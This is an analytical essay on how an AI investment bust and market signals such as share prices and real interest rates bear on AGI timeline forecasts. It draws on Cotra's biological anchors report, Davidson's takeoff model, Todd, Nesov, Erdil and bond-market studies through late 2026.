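Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, each predicted AGI in the late 2020s. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, they based their dates on how many operations a second the human brain performs. The roboticist Hans Moravec had used the same approach in 1988 to predict AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

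These forecasts are based on the price of computing in general. A crash would change them only if it stopped chipmakers from improving their products, and the dot-com crash did not. Kurzweil and Legg kept to roughly the same dates through that crash and the financial crisis of 2008. But neither crash tested what would happen if AI lost its funding, because AI had so little funding at the time.

Surveys leave respondents to decide what the economy will do. In 2023 the median answer from AI researchers was 2047 under one definition of AGI and 2116 under another. Respondents had to assume science would continue without major disruption. Some may have thought a deep recession would break that condition and others that it wouldn't, so we can't tell from their answers how much delay they expected from a bust. The answers also changed a great deal depending on whether respondents were asked for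 the probability by a given year or the year for a given probability.

Forecasts on forecasting sites account for investment busts, at least in principle, because the questions are about when AGI will arrive, whatever delays it. In December 2025, a combined forecast from two of these sites, Metaculus and Manifold, gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2030. But a single probability doesn't show how much of the expected delay is due to money.

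### Willingness to spend in the biological anchors report

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report was the first of the major forecasts to give spending its own term. In simplified form, a developer can train AGI once

D × P ≥ R / A

D is the most anyone will pay for computing in one training run, and P is the number of operations a dollar buys. R is the number of operations AGI would have needed with 2020 methods, and A is how much more efficient methods have become since then. Cotra estimated R from comparisons with biology, such as the computing done by a human brain, and gave it a very wide probability distribution.

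In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar explains how Cotra forecast spending on training runs. Cotra assumed that the largest run would cost $1 billion in 2025. The leading technology companies held $50 billion to $100 billion in cash and had market values about ten times as large, and she thought they could borrow up to half of their market value. She concluded that by 2040 a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on an AGI project, including about $100 billion on the final training run. Reaching that level would require spending on the largest run to double roughly every two years. She assumed that growth would then slow until spending reached a ceiling of about 1 percent of the largest economy's output.

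Share prices therefore matter even in this long-range forecast. A company worth $1 trillion could borrow up to $500 billion, but only $250 billion if its share price halved.

In a 2022 update, Cotra wrote that after "a major market downturn" a billion-dollar training run by 2025 seemed a little less likely. Her caution was justified, since the International AI Safety Report put the cost of a leading run at roughly $500 million in early 2026. But in the same update she moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, so other considerations outweighed the downturn.

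Cotra's model is much more sensitive to a lasting change in how fast spending grows. In a 2022 tournament, about 30 superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, predicted the cost of the largest AI training runs up to 2050. Their answers implied spending would double every 8.4 years, compared with every 2.5 years in Cotra's forecast from 2025 onwards. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' figures for spending, chip prices and algorithms into the model, its median moved from 2050 to about 2090. The chance that someone could afford the necessary computing by 2050 fell from 46 percent to 20 percent. Slower spending growth was the largest single cause.

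The superforecasters underestimated spending, at least in the short term. They expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, but developers had already exceeded that by 2023. They also did not accept Cotra's model as a whole, and when asked directly, they gave AGI only a 13 percent chance by 2070.

### What the report got wrong

Cotra's original median now looks about 20 years too late, mainly because she underestimated algorithmic progress. Scott Alexander compares her assumptions with later data in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) and finds that the report was fairly close on both spending and the price of computing. But Cotra had expected methods to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, while Epoch AI's figures put the gain at about 200 percent. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

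Cotra said she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other major part of the model. Her estimate relied mainly on one study of image recognition, where researchers had already made most of the easy improvements.

The faster growth also makes a one-time spending cut less important. Suppose a bust halves what a developer will spend on a training run, and spending then grows at its old rate from the lower level. Making up the loss takes six and a half months if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, and about three and a half months if it grows 10.7-fold. Even a tenfold cut would take only about a year to make up at the faster rate.

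Those delays are probably too short, because the model leaves out the possibility that a cut in D also slows the growth of A.

Some forecasters who adapted the model account for economic trouble by judgement instead of calculation. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* puts more weight on late dates to allow for economic disruption, pandemics, wars and unknown problems. This is sensible, but readers can't tell how much of the adjustment is for a bust.

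Cotra's own timeline has become much shorter. She told Robert Wiblin in an interview that she expected AI to outperform top human experts in the early 2030s. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), written in August, she reviewed ten predictions from January and judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had expected. AI was well ahead of her forecast in mathematics, but still seemed far from being able to organise a wedding. She wrote that an intelligence explosion, in which AI research accelerates dramatically, "really could be this year". On that view, an investment bust in 2027 could come too late to delay it.

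### Models in which progress attracts money

In Cotra's model, spending follows a path set in advance, while in Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model it responds to AI progress. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson explains that investors spend more as AGI gets closer, and that the extra money pays for larger training runs and for research into better chips and algorithms. A funding shock would therefore affect all three. But if AI kept improving during a bust, its new abilities would give investors a reason to return.

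Davidson's best guess, in a report for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, is that AGI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as an AI that can readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks. Anything from ten times to 100 million times as much seemed plausible. If spending stopped growing while chips and methods kept improving at their old rates, a 10,000-fold increase would take about six years instead of four. The delay would be about six months for a tenfold increase and more than four years for a 100-million-fold one.

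Davidson's median was 2043 according to Astral Codex Ten and 2040 according to the AI Futures Project. With Epoch AI's newer data, the same model gives about 2030. GATE, an Epoch AI model that estimates the compute needed for AGI in a similar way, gives 2034 with its median settings.

In the AI Futures Project's forecasts, slower growth in investment can also delay AGI, as can limits on chips, energy and recruitment. In December 2025, Eli Lifland's overall forecast for the automated coder had a median of mid-2032, with a 10 percent chance of arrival by mid-2027 and a 10 percent chance of arrival after 2085. That range allows for a long slowdown, whatever its cause. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that early in 2026 Lifland moved his median to mid-2030, while Kokotajlo moved his from late 2029 to mid-2028. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* reports that by October the group expected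 an automated coder around 2027 to 2030, and AI better than human experts at almost all cognitive tasks one to three years after that.

In the group's later forecasts, Lifland and colleagues give their August 2026 dates on the assumption that developers go "as fast as is technically feasible". A company that can't afford chips is going slower than that, so, read literally, the dates assume there is no bust. Anyone who thinks a bust is likely would expect the milestones somewhat later than the published dates.

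### AGI by about 2030, or a longer wait

Benjamin Todd argues that the next few years are unusually important because AI will either become good enough to sustain its own progress or run short of the inputs that have driven progress so far. In the October 2026 update of his 80,000 Hours article, he expects it to become clear between 2028 and 2032 which of these will happen. If AI can't contribute enough to AI research by then, he thinks the yearly chance of AGI will fall substantially.

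Companies are building data centres that could train a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute in 2028. Another hundredfold increase would cost trillions of dollars, which investors could afford only if AI revenue also reached trillions. Todd thinks that could happen within one to three years on current trends.

Todd considers chips the harder limit. Once AI uses most of the advanced chip production, computing power might grow only about 50 percent a year. Progress that used to take two years would then take three to five, or five to seven if growth in the research workforce also slowed sharply. Electricity could also be a limit. Todd estimates that AI chips will use at least 4 percent of US electricity by 2028, so a further tenfold increase would require 40 percent or more.

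Companies might overcome these physical limits by spending more. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so they could pay two or three times as much for it. TSMC could build factories faster if its customers had trillions in revenue. But this works only if revenue keeps growing, and a bust would remove the money needed.

Todd expects that an economic crisis would delay larger training runs by several years. But he thinks that if revenue growth stopped now, at least one of xAI, Meta and Google would probably still attempt the next large run, at $10 billion, because companies already have nearly enough chips in place.

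Todd's 2025 *The case for AGI by 2030* and its 2026 version both put the bottlenecks around 2030, even though AI improved between them. In the 2025 version, current trends led to AI that could complete projects lasting several weeks, which the 2026 version changes to several months.

Vladimir Nesov also divides the future in two, but uses a different milestone, the start of AI's takeoff towards superintelligence. In August 2026, Nesov gave a 50 percent chance that this would happen by 2032, or around 11 percent a year. *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* describes a slower route if it does not. By 2032, developers have AI that can learn almost any job, but only slowly, because each new set of skills requires the next model, which is weeks or months away. This AI makes robots useful for most work by about 2034, and industry takes another three to five years to switch to building them. The robots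 then build more robots. If their number doubles every year, industrial capacity grows a thousandfold in ten years, and by 2044 to 2050 there are enough chips to train new models 1,000 times faster. Nesov expects superintelligence by about 2050 on this route, and rules out a date after 2060 unless there is a ban, a pause or some other disruption.

Many people would count Nesov's slow-learning AI as AGI, so the longer wait is for superintelligence. Nesov attributes that wait to shortages of chipmaking machines and skilled workers. But the slower route still depends on investors, because somebody has to pay for the robot factories. One reader expected investors to fund the factories before robots were profitable, as they had done with data centres. Nesov replied that spending on AI data centres reached $1 trillion a year only some years after investors could see the profits. After a bust, investors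 would probably wait for profits again, which would make Nesov's later dates more likely.

### How a bust changes the probabilities

Todd gives a 40 percent chance of transformative AI in the next few years, a further 30 percent chance before 2036, and 30 percent for everything else, including much later dates. If the first period runs from 2027 to 2029 and the second from 2030 to 2035, the 40 percent chance is equivalent to about 16 percent a year for three years. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2029, the chance that it arrives in the next six years is 50 percent, or about 11 percent a year. Todd gives no yearly figure after 2035, so this example uses 4 percent.

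Suppose a bust begins in January 2028 and reduces the yearly chance to 4 percent. The bust either lasts three years, after which the yearly chances resume where they left off, or is permanent. The last row of the table allows for chips already on order by assuming that a permanent bust doesn't affect research for the first two years.

| | By end of 2029 | By end of 2035 | By end of 2050 | Median |
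|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bust | 40% | 70% | 84% | mid-2031 |
| Three-year bust | 22% | 62% | 84% | mid-2033 |
| Permanent bust | 22% | 39% | 67% | late 2040 |
| Permanent bust, felt after two years | 40% | 53% | 75% | mid-2034 |

The three-year bust delays the median arrival of AGI by two years but doesn't change the chance that it arrives by 2050, because the years with a high chance of success still come, only later. A permanent bust raises the chance that AGI has not arrived by 2050 from 16 percent to 33 percent.

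The median alone can be misleading. The median arrival dates under a three-year bust and a permanent bust with a two-year lag are only a year apart, but the chance that the milestone has not arrived by the end of 2050 is 16 percent in the first case and 25 percent in the second.

The results depend heavily on how far the yearly chance falls. If the permanent bust reduced it to 8 percent instead of 4, the median would be 2034 instead of 2040. Todd's odds are also very rough, and Todd says they can move by 25 percentage points from day to day. They exclude a major pause but not an economic crisis, so they already allow for some chance of a bust. Odds that assumed no bust would be a little higher, so the effect of a bust would be a little larger than the table shows.

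### People who expect a bust

Some people think a bust is likely and still expect AI to transform the economy. In 2024 a contributor to the EA Forum, an online forum for effective altruism, estimated a more than 80 percent chance that AI investment would fall sharply within five years and AI shares would crash. The contributor also thought technology companies could build robots within 20 years that automated major kinds of physical work.

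By 2025 the contributor's estimate had fallen to 40 percent and then risen to 70 percent for a bust by August 2029. The reasons to expect a bust included OpenAI's losses, cheap competing models from China and the risk of a recession. The reasons to doubt one were that the US government might support AI companies for military purposes and that researchers might find a more efficient design. Some of the commercial reasons to expect a bust have since weakened because revenue has grown quickly and Anthropic's cash flow has turned positive.

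The prediction requires investment and share prices to stay down for only three months. A bust that short might hardly delay AGI at all. How long a bust lasts matters more than whether one happens. Even a 70 percent chance of the three-year bust in the table would move the combined median only from mid-2031 to the end of 2032, while the same chance of the immediate, permanent bust would move it to 2036.

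Other people expect a bust because they doubt the technology. *If an AI financial bubble popped how much would that change* argues that language models have basic weaknesses, that each tenfold increase in compute brings less practical benefit and is harder to pay for, and that developers are probably running out of training data. On this view, the same weaknesses cause both the bust and the long wait for AGI, so more money would delay the bust without bringing AGI much closer.

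### Long timelines that don't depend on a bust

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) that AI would probably take about 20 years to automate all remote work, with a 30 percent chance of doing so within ten. His forecast assumes slower growth but does not depend on a crash.

Erdil measures AI's progress by Nvidia's revenue. American workers earn about $7.4 trillion a year in jobs they can do from home, and Erdil puts the worldwide figure at roughly $20 trillion. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at its average exponential rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. But fast-growing industries usually slow down. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, then grew about ten times more slowly after the dot-com boom. Erdil therefore expects Nvidia's growth rate to fall by about 30 percent each time its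 revenue doubles.

Nvidia's revenue has since grown quickly. Its latest quarterly figure of $115.8 billion is equivalent to about $463 billion a year, so annual revenue would have to double another 5.4 times to reach $20 trillion. At one doubling a year, that would happen in 2032. If growth slows by 30 percent with each doubling, it would take about 17 years, until around 2043. Strong results since 2025 have barely changed the slower forecast, because the assumed slowdown accounts for nearly all of the wait.

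Todd uses revenue too but expects less of a slowdown. Leading AI companies earn about $100 billion a year. If that tripled every year, it would reach $10 trillion around 2030, a level Todd associates with systems close to AGI. If it grew by only 50 percent a year, it would not reach that level until 2038. So a bust that lowered revenue growth for many years would move Todd's revenue-based date towards Erdil's, even if research never stopped.

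Erdil has technical reasons as well. One is Moravec's paradox, the observation that some tasks that are easy for people are hard for computers. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about 1,000 times faster at translation, but in 2025 they were less than ten times faster at research tasks that required many steps. Erdil also doubts that AI can greatly speed up its own development without more chips and real-world data. Erdil gives about a 10 percent chance that algorithmic progress will accelerate tenfold within a decade without much new compute.

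In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives a median of 50 years for AI that could sustain itself without people, while Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten. Lee's estimate is long largely because such AI would need robots, power stations and chip factories that it could run by itself. Even if a bust did not delay the software, the cost of building these could keep the milestone sensitive to investment for much longer.

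Spending also affects Erdil's estimate through the number of chips needed to do the world's remote work. Erdil expects AI to overtake human work in economic importance at around the point when the chips running it have more computing power than all human brains combined. If chips keep improving at their recent rate, in 20 years $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains. Spending $1 trillion a year, close to what analysts expect the hyperscalers to spend from 2027, would buy roughly as much computing power as humanity has. Erdil's 20-year forecast could therefore hold even if AI spending hardly grew for a long period, provided that chips kept improving.

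## Whether market mood is evidence about AGI

A market crash could change an AGI forecast even if researchers kept all their chips, because investors might know something about the technology that forecasters don't. How much the forecast should change depends on why investors are selling.

### The argument that a bubble rules out AGI

Some people think that if AI spending is a bubble and investors lose their money, then language models were never a path to AGI. They reason that AGI would be worth trillions of dollars a year, so today's spending on language models would be a bargain if it led to AGI soon.

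McMahon made a version of this argument in The American Prospect in September 2025, a month after OpenAI released GPT-5. McMahon thought the model's poor reception showed that AGI was out of reach with current methods and that investors' bets on it would fail. In October, David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, wrote that "nothing short of AGI will be enough to justify the investments" then being proposed, according to Milmo's *‘We could hit a wall’*.

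Cahn claims that the investments will lose money without AGI. But the bubble argument holds only if they would make money with AGI, and investors can lose money even on a technology that works.

AI companies may build too much too soon, as telecom companies did while internet traffic was doubling every year. A company that borrows until 2029 to prepare for AGI can go bankrupt if AGI doesn't arrive until 2031.

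Competition can also take away the profits. Suppose AGI saves businesses $10 trillion a year and costs $1 trillion a year to run. If one company controlled it, that company might charge $6 trillion and make $5 trillion in profit. If five companies had equally good systems, they would undercut each other until the price was close to $1 trillion, and their customers would keep nearly all the gain.

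Rising interest rates can also lower share prices without any bad news about AI, and they contributed to the fall in autumn 2026.

AGI could even hurt AI shares directly. *Finance and AI Timelines*, a forum post written in response to *AI 2027*, argues that Nvidia would be worthless in a world with AGI because AI could design the chips itself. That is probably too strong, since Nvidia also has customers, software and a place in the queue at TSMC. But share prices do seem to react to such fears. In February 2026, an essay by the research firm Citrini described a scenario in which AI replaced so many office workers that consumer spending collapsed. Share prices fell after the essay spread online, according to the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). Halperin, an economist, was not convinced by the essay, but if it did cause the fall,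 investors were selling because they feared that AI would be too capable.

A boom also doesn't prove that AGI is near. The technology analyst Benedict Evans told Milmo that AI could justify the spending by changing advertising, search and software, whether or not it led to AGI.

*Finance and AI Timelines* compares company valuations to infer how transformative investors expected AI to be. In 2025 investors valued OpenAI at $260 billion, Anthropic at $61.5 billion and Safe Superintelligence, which had no products, at $32 billion. The post suggests that all three had a similar chance of building AGI, so OpenAI's higher value must have come from ChatGPT's popularity. It concludes that investors expected AI to be about as transformative as the search engine.

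The three companies' chances were probably not equal, and a developer with more customers can afford more research. The prices also changed. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it raised more money than the whole company had been worth in that comparison. By then investors had learned a lot about how much customers would pay for AI, but that is only indirect evidence about AGI.

### What interest rates should show

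Share prices reflect both beliefs about AI and beliefs about which companies will profit from it. To avoid this problem, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, looked at real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation). People have little reason to save now if they expect to be much richer, or dead, in ten years. If many people expected either outcome, fewer would lend, and borrowers would have to offer higher real rates.

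Economists often write the relationship like this:

r = ρ + θg + p

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ measures impatience, g is expected consumption growth, θ measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer, and p is the yearly chance of extinction. If ρ is 1 percent, θ is 1 and p is zero, growth of 2 percent a year gives a real rate of 3 percent. Halperin's benchmark for transformative AI is growth of about 30 percent a year, which would give a rate of about 31 percent.

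In their original 2023 forum post, Chow and colleagues noted that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They argued that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or investors were badly underestimating it. By the end of March 2026, the 30-year real rate in the United States had risen to 2.75 percent. Halperin said this was the highest in 20 to 25 years but far below what it would be if investors shared Silicon Valley's expectations.

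The test works well only for confident beliefs. Suppose investors think there is a 10 percent chance that AI will make money useless to them within 30 years, because they will be either dead or extremely rich. A bond that makes a single payment in 30 years should be worth 10 percent less, which raises its annual yield by only about 0.35 percentage points. A 20 percent chance adds about 0.7 points and a 50 percent chance about 2.3. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't think such a change is nearly certain, but the effect of a 10 or 20 percent chance would be hard to distinguish from everything else that affects rates. Halperin likewise said that growth of 5 percent a year, which would be extraordinary for the United States, would be hard to detect in interest rates.

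### Replies to the interest-rate argument

One reply is that an investor who bets on AGI and wins would collect the money just when it had stopped mattering, so well-informed investors have no reason to push interest rates up. They could spend more of their own savings, but even billionaires can't spend enough to affect the world's supply of capital. On this view, rates would rise only once tens of millions of ordinary savers changed their behaviour, so rates measure the opinions of the middle class rather than those of experts.

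This is only partly convincing. If the yield on a 30-year bond rises by one percentage point, the bond loses about a quarter of its value at once, so someone who bet against it could spend the profit years before AGI. But that only works if other investors change their minds in time. People who expect powerful AI soon can also make a more obvious bet by buying AI shares.

People might not save less, either. Someone who fears losing a job to AI may save more, and someone who fears extinction may still plan for survival, since savings are useless otherwise. The writer Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), adds that growth can bring better goods as well as more of them. If a dollar will buy something far better in 2040 than it does today, such as a cure for a disease, it makes sense to save it.

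In economic models, expectations of transformative AI can raise or lower interest rates, depending on who gains from AI. Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households that compete for wealth because it will determine their share of the income from AI. In this model, expectations alone could raise interest rates well before any breakthrough. A later Maresca paper, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), allows for differences between households. In its main calculation, growth rises from 2 percent to 11 percent a year, but the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero.

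### How bonds react to AI news

The best evidence is how interest rates move when new models come out. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If good news about AI raised expected growth as Chow and colleagues describe, long-term rates should have risen.

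Yields fell instead, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases by whether the median date for AGI on Metaculus moved earlier around them, as it did for 17, or later, as it did for 13. Yields fell mainly around the releases where the date moved earlier.

To check whether this was chance, the two economists repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates. The result was statistically significant over 15 trading days either side of a release, even after they corrected for testing many kinds of bond, but not over 30 days either side. There were only 30 releases, many of them close together, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong.

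The direction of the change is harder to explain. Investors may have come to expect less growth, or become less worried about extinction. Wealthy households may have gained most from the news and put some of their gains into safe bonds. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* also questions whether falling yields mean investors expect less growth. Andrews and Farboodi mention related work on another explanation, that faster growth would help the US government pay its debts and so make its bonds safer. They also describe a follow-up study, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI (2025)*, which found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones.

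So investors do seem to care about AI progress, but a change in interest rates doesn't show whether they expect AGI sooner or later.

### The high rates of 2026

Real rates rose substantially in 2026, which could look like the signal Chow and colleagues were looking for. In *Is It Real?*, Chinn (2026) found that most of the rise in ten-year US yields since late February came from real rates rather than expected inflation. By mid-November, long-term real yields were the highest in more than two decades, according to EconoTimes' *Brooks Warns Rising U.S. Real Yields Could Push Economy Toward Recession* (2026).

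High interest rates have at least two other possible explanations. Robertson (2026), in *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reports that both AI companies and governments were selling many more bonds. When more borrowers compete for the same savings, rates rise. If AI companies are responsible, high rates are evidence of how much they are building, but not of whether they will succeed.

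The economist Robin Brooks concludes that investors' worries about government debt, rather than AI borrowing, have been pushing up long-term interest rates. If AI borrowing had been responsible, a sharp fall in AI shares in early November should have lowered those rates, but Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, found that it had almost no effect. One week is a short test, and other news could have hidden a small effect.

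Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, used a longer period and studied the natural rate of interest, the real short-term rate that would remain once temporary shocks had passed. Estimates of it have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. They added up its changes in the three days around each piece of AI news and found a total fall of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government budgets explained only about a fifth of the rise, and they call the rest a puzzle.

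Even the high real interest rates of 2026 may be too low for an ordinary productivity boom. During the boom that began in the mid-1990s, American output per hour grew by 3.6 percent a year, up from 1.7 percent before. Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, argues that if AI were going to repeat this, real rates should be higher than they are. The rates of 2026 are therefore poor evidence that investors expect AGI soon. They are also poor evidence that AGI is far away, since economists don't agree on whether AGI would raise or lower rates.

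### When one cause moves both

In January 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Guardian there was "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall", meaning that researchers would run into a difficulty they couldn't quickly solve. Many investors were counting on steady progress, so hitting a wall could cause a financial crash. Bengio also said this was unlikely and that progress would probably continue.

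In Bengio's scenario, the wall both causes the crash and delays AGI, so statisticians would call it a common cause. Someone who saw only the crash and the delay might think that lost funding had slowed research, even if no researcher had lost any computing power. A crash caused by high interest rates would not be evidence of a wall.

The November 2026 sell-off doesn't look like Bengio's scenario. Pretentious Penguin was struck that shares were falling on the same day as remarkable news about AI in mathematics.

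### How far a bust should move an estimate

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2030. If AGI is coming by then, there is a 30 percent chance of a bust in the next year. If it is further away, the chance is 40 percent. After a bust, Bayes' rule gives the new chance of AGI by 2030:

(0.4 × 0.3) / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 33%

The forecaster should lower the estimate by seven percentage points, which is less than many people's estimates change from month to month. The table compares this with two stronger signals and leaves out any delay the bust itself would cause.

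| Chance of a bust if AGI is near | Chance of a bust if AGI is far | Chance of AGI by 2030 after a bust | After a year without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 33% | 44% |
| 20% | 60% | 18% | 57% |
| 0% | 40% | 0% | 53% |

Anyone who would lower an estimate after a bust has to raise it if no bust comes, as the last column shows. Otherwise they would expect the estimate to fall on average, and they should lower it today. In the first row, the forecaster gives a bust a 36 percent chance, and the two possible new estimates, weighted by their chances, average exactly 40 percent, the starting estimate.

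The last row represents the argument that a bubble rules out AGI. If a bust were impossible with AGI near, three years without one would raise the probability of AGI by 2030 from 40 to 76 percent, so to be consistent, people who make this argument would have had to become much more confident in AGI during the boom.

The common cause changes the calculation. Suppose AI progress has a 20 percent chance of disappointing over the year if AGI is near and a 60 percent chance if it is far. Suppose also that a bust has a 50 percent chance if progress disappoints and a 25 percent chance if it doesn't. The chance of a bust is then 30 percent if AGI is near and 40 percent if it is far, the same as in the first row.

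A forecaster who gives AGI a 40 percent chance and then sees disappointing progress should cut the estimate to 18 percent. If a bust follows, the estimate should stay at 18 percent, because the bust adds nothing to what the forecaster already knew. Counting it as separate evidence would wrongly lower the estimate to 14 percent. If a bust instead follows a year of good progress, the estimate should be 57 percent, up from 40.

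A bust may provide some evidence about AGI, because investors sometimes have information that forecasters can't get, such as a large customer's plans to cancel a contract. But a forecaster who can look directly at new models and their sales should usually give those much more weight than share prices.

### The fall in chip shares in September 2026

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development of the most capable models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. When American markets opened on Monday, the main index of chip companies fell by almost 6 percent, according to *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026). The Chinese commentary *5000亿美元的噪音* (格隆, 2026) put the worldwide loss for chip and AI hardware companies at more than $500 billion.

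The companies that buy the chips did better. Alphabet rose almost 2 percent, and Microsoft and Meta about 1.5 percent, while Amazon fell 1.6 percent. The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that if AI progress slowed, these companies could stop building data centres and collect the profits from the ones they had. The Nasdaq lost only 1 percent, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026).

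The split suggests that investors were reacting to news about the pace of AI and not just selling everything. But nobody can say exactly how much of the fall was due to Amodei, because oil had also risen above $108 a barrel that day, the ten-year US yield had touched 5 percent, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates that week.

The fall also wasn't evidence that AGI was technically further away. Amodei had called for a slowdown after alarming demonstrations of what AI could do in cyberattacks, and models that dangerously capable suggest, if anything, that AGI was closer. A slowdown could still delay AGI, but Luria doubted that one would happen, since no company had announced a halt to training. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein, quoted in Caixin's *全球芯片、AI股齐跌 Anthropic、OpenAI等呼吁放缓AI引发恐慌* (2026), pointed out that a slowdown would not stop development and that most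 demand for AI chips came from running models, not training them.

An open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and 格隆 notes that markets hardly reacted. By 2026 the people asking for a slowdown ran the companies that would have to carry it out, so investors had more reason to take them seriously. Amodei's essay was still more useful for forecasting AGI than the share prices were.

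### Whether forecasters follow the mood

If forecasters simply followed the market, their predicted dates for AGI should move later after sell-offs and earlier during booms. There have been three good opportunities to check this since the start of 2025.

On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost 17 percent of its value, almost $600 billion, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that it said had been cheap to train. Less than a week earlier, Amodei had said in Davos that AI would surpass almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Two days after the crash, he gave the same dates in an essay about DeepSeek. Amodei was not neutral, since Anthropic was raising money at the time. But investors sold Nvidia because they thought AI might need fewer chips, which was no reason to expect AGI later.

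Metaculus shows little lasting change either. In December 2024, its forecasters gave AGI a 50 percent chance by 2031. A year later, after DeepSeek and GPT-5, the combined forecast from Metaculus and Manifold was a 50 percent chance by 2030. The two forecasts don't cover exactly the same questions, and comparing forecasts a year apart can miss a temporary reaction.

The disappointment over GPT-5 in August 2025 affected forecasters more than investors. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out that April, and around 2030 by November. He said progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario. AI shares dipped in August but soon recovered, and in October, while Kokotajlo's date was moving later, Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion. His forecasts moved earlier again in early 2026, after he saw what Anthropic's new models could do.

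The third opportunity was the sell-off of autumn 2026. On 25 November, days after the worst of it, Shane Legg gave a provisional 65 percent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). In 2023 he had given AGI a 50 percent chance by 2028, so the sell-off had not made him more cautious. Cahn, the Sequoia partner, also called AI stronger than ever that autumn. Legg works for Google DeepMind, and Cahn's firm has invested in AI companies, including OpenAI, so both have reasons to sound confident. Cahn's remark is weaker evidence because it gives no date or probability to check later.

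Surveys of experts are too infrequent to show a reaction to one bad week. The median date in a large survey of AI researchers moved from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 in 2023. Technology shares were falling during the first survey and had recovered by the second. This doesn't show that the researchers followed the market, because OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the surveys, which gave researchers and investors the same reason to become more optimistic.

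These examples suggest that well-known forecasters respond mainly to new AI models, but these forecasters are a small and unusual group. Most of them have published their reasons in detail and would be embarrassed to change their dates because the Nasdaq fell for a week. People who pay less attention to AI may rely more on market headlines.

### Who was right about the past 18 months

Forecasters can ignore the market and still be wrong. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were also too cautious, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

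Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he predicted that AI would score only 32 percent on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 94 percent by September.

Anyone who became much more pessimistic after GPT-5's poor reception would have done badly on these questions. This is evidence against McMahon's view that progress was running out, and against using public disappointment to predict what the next models will do. It also suggests that the people closest to the technology deserve some attention despite their financial interest in it.

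Todd's comparison is less useful for predicting AGI itself. Revenue and test scores are easier to measure than general ability. The forecasts were also not independent, because one stretch of unexpectedly fast progress could make most of them wrong at once. And the 18 months included no bust, so they can't show whether the same experts and company leaders would judge progress well once the money started to run out.
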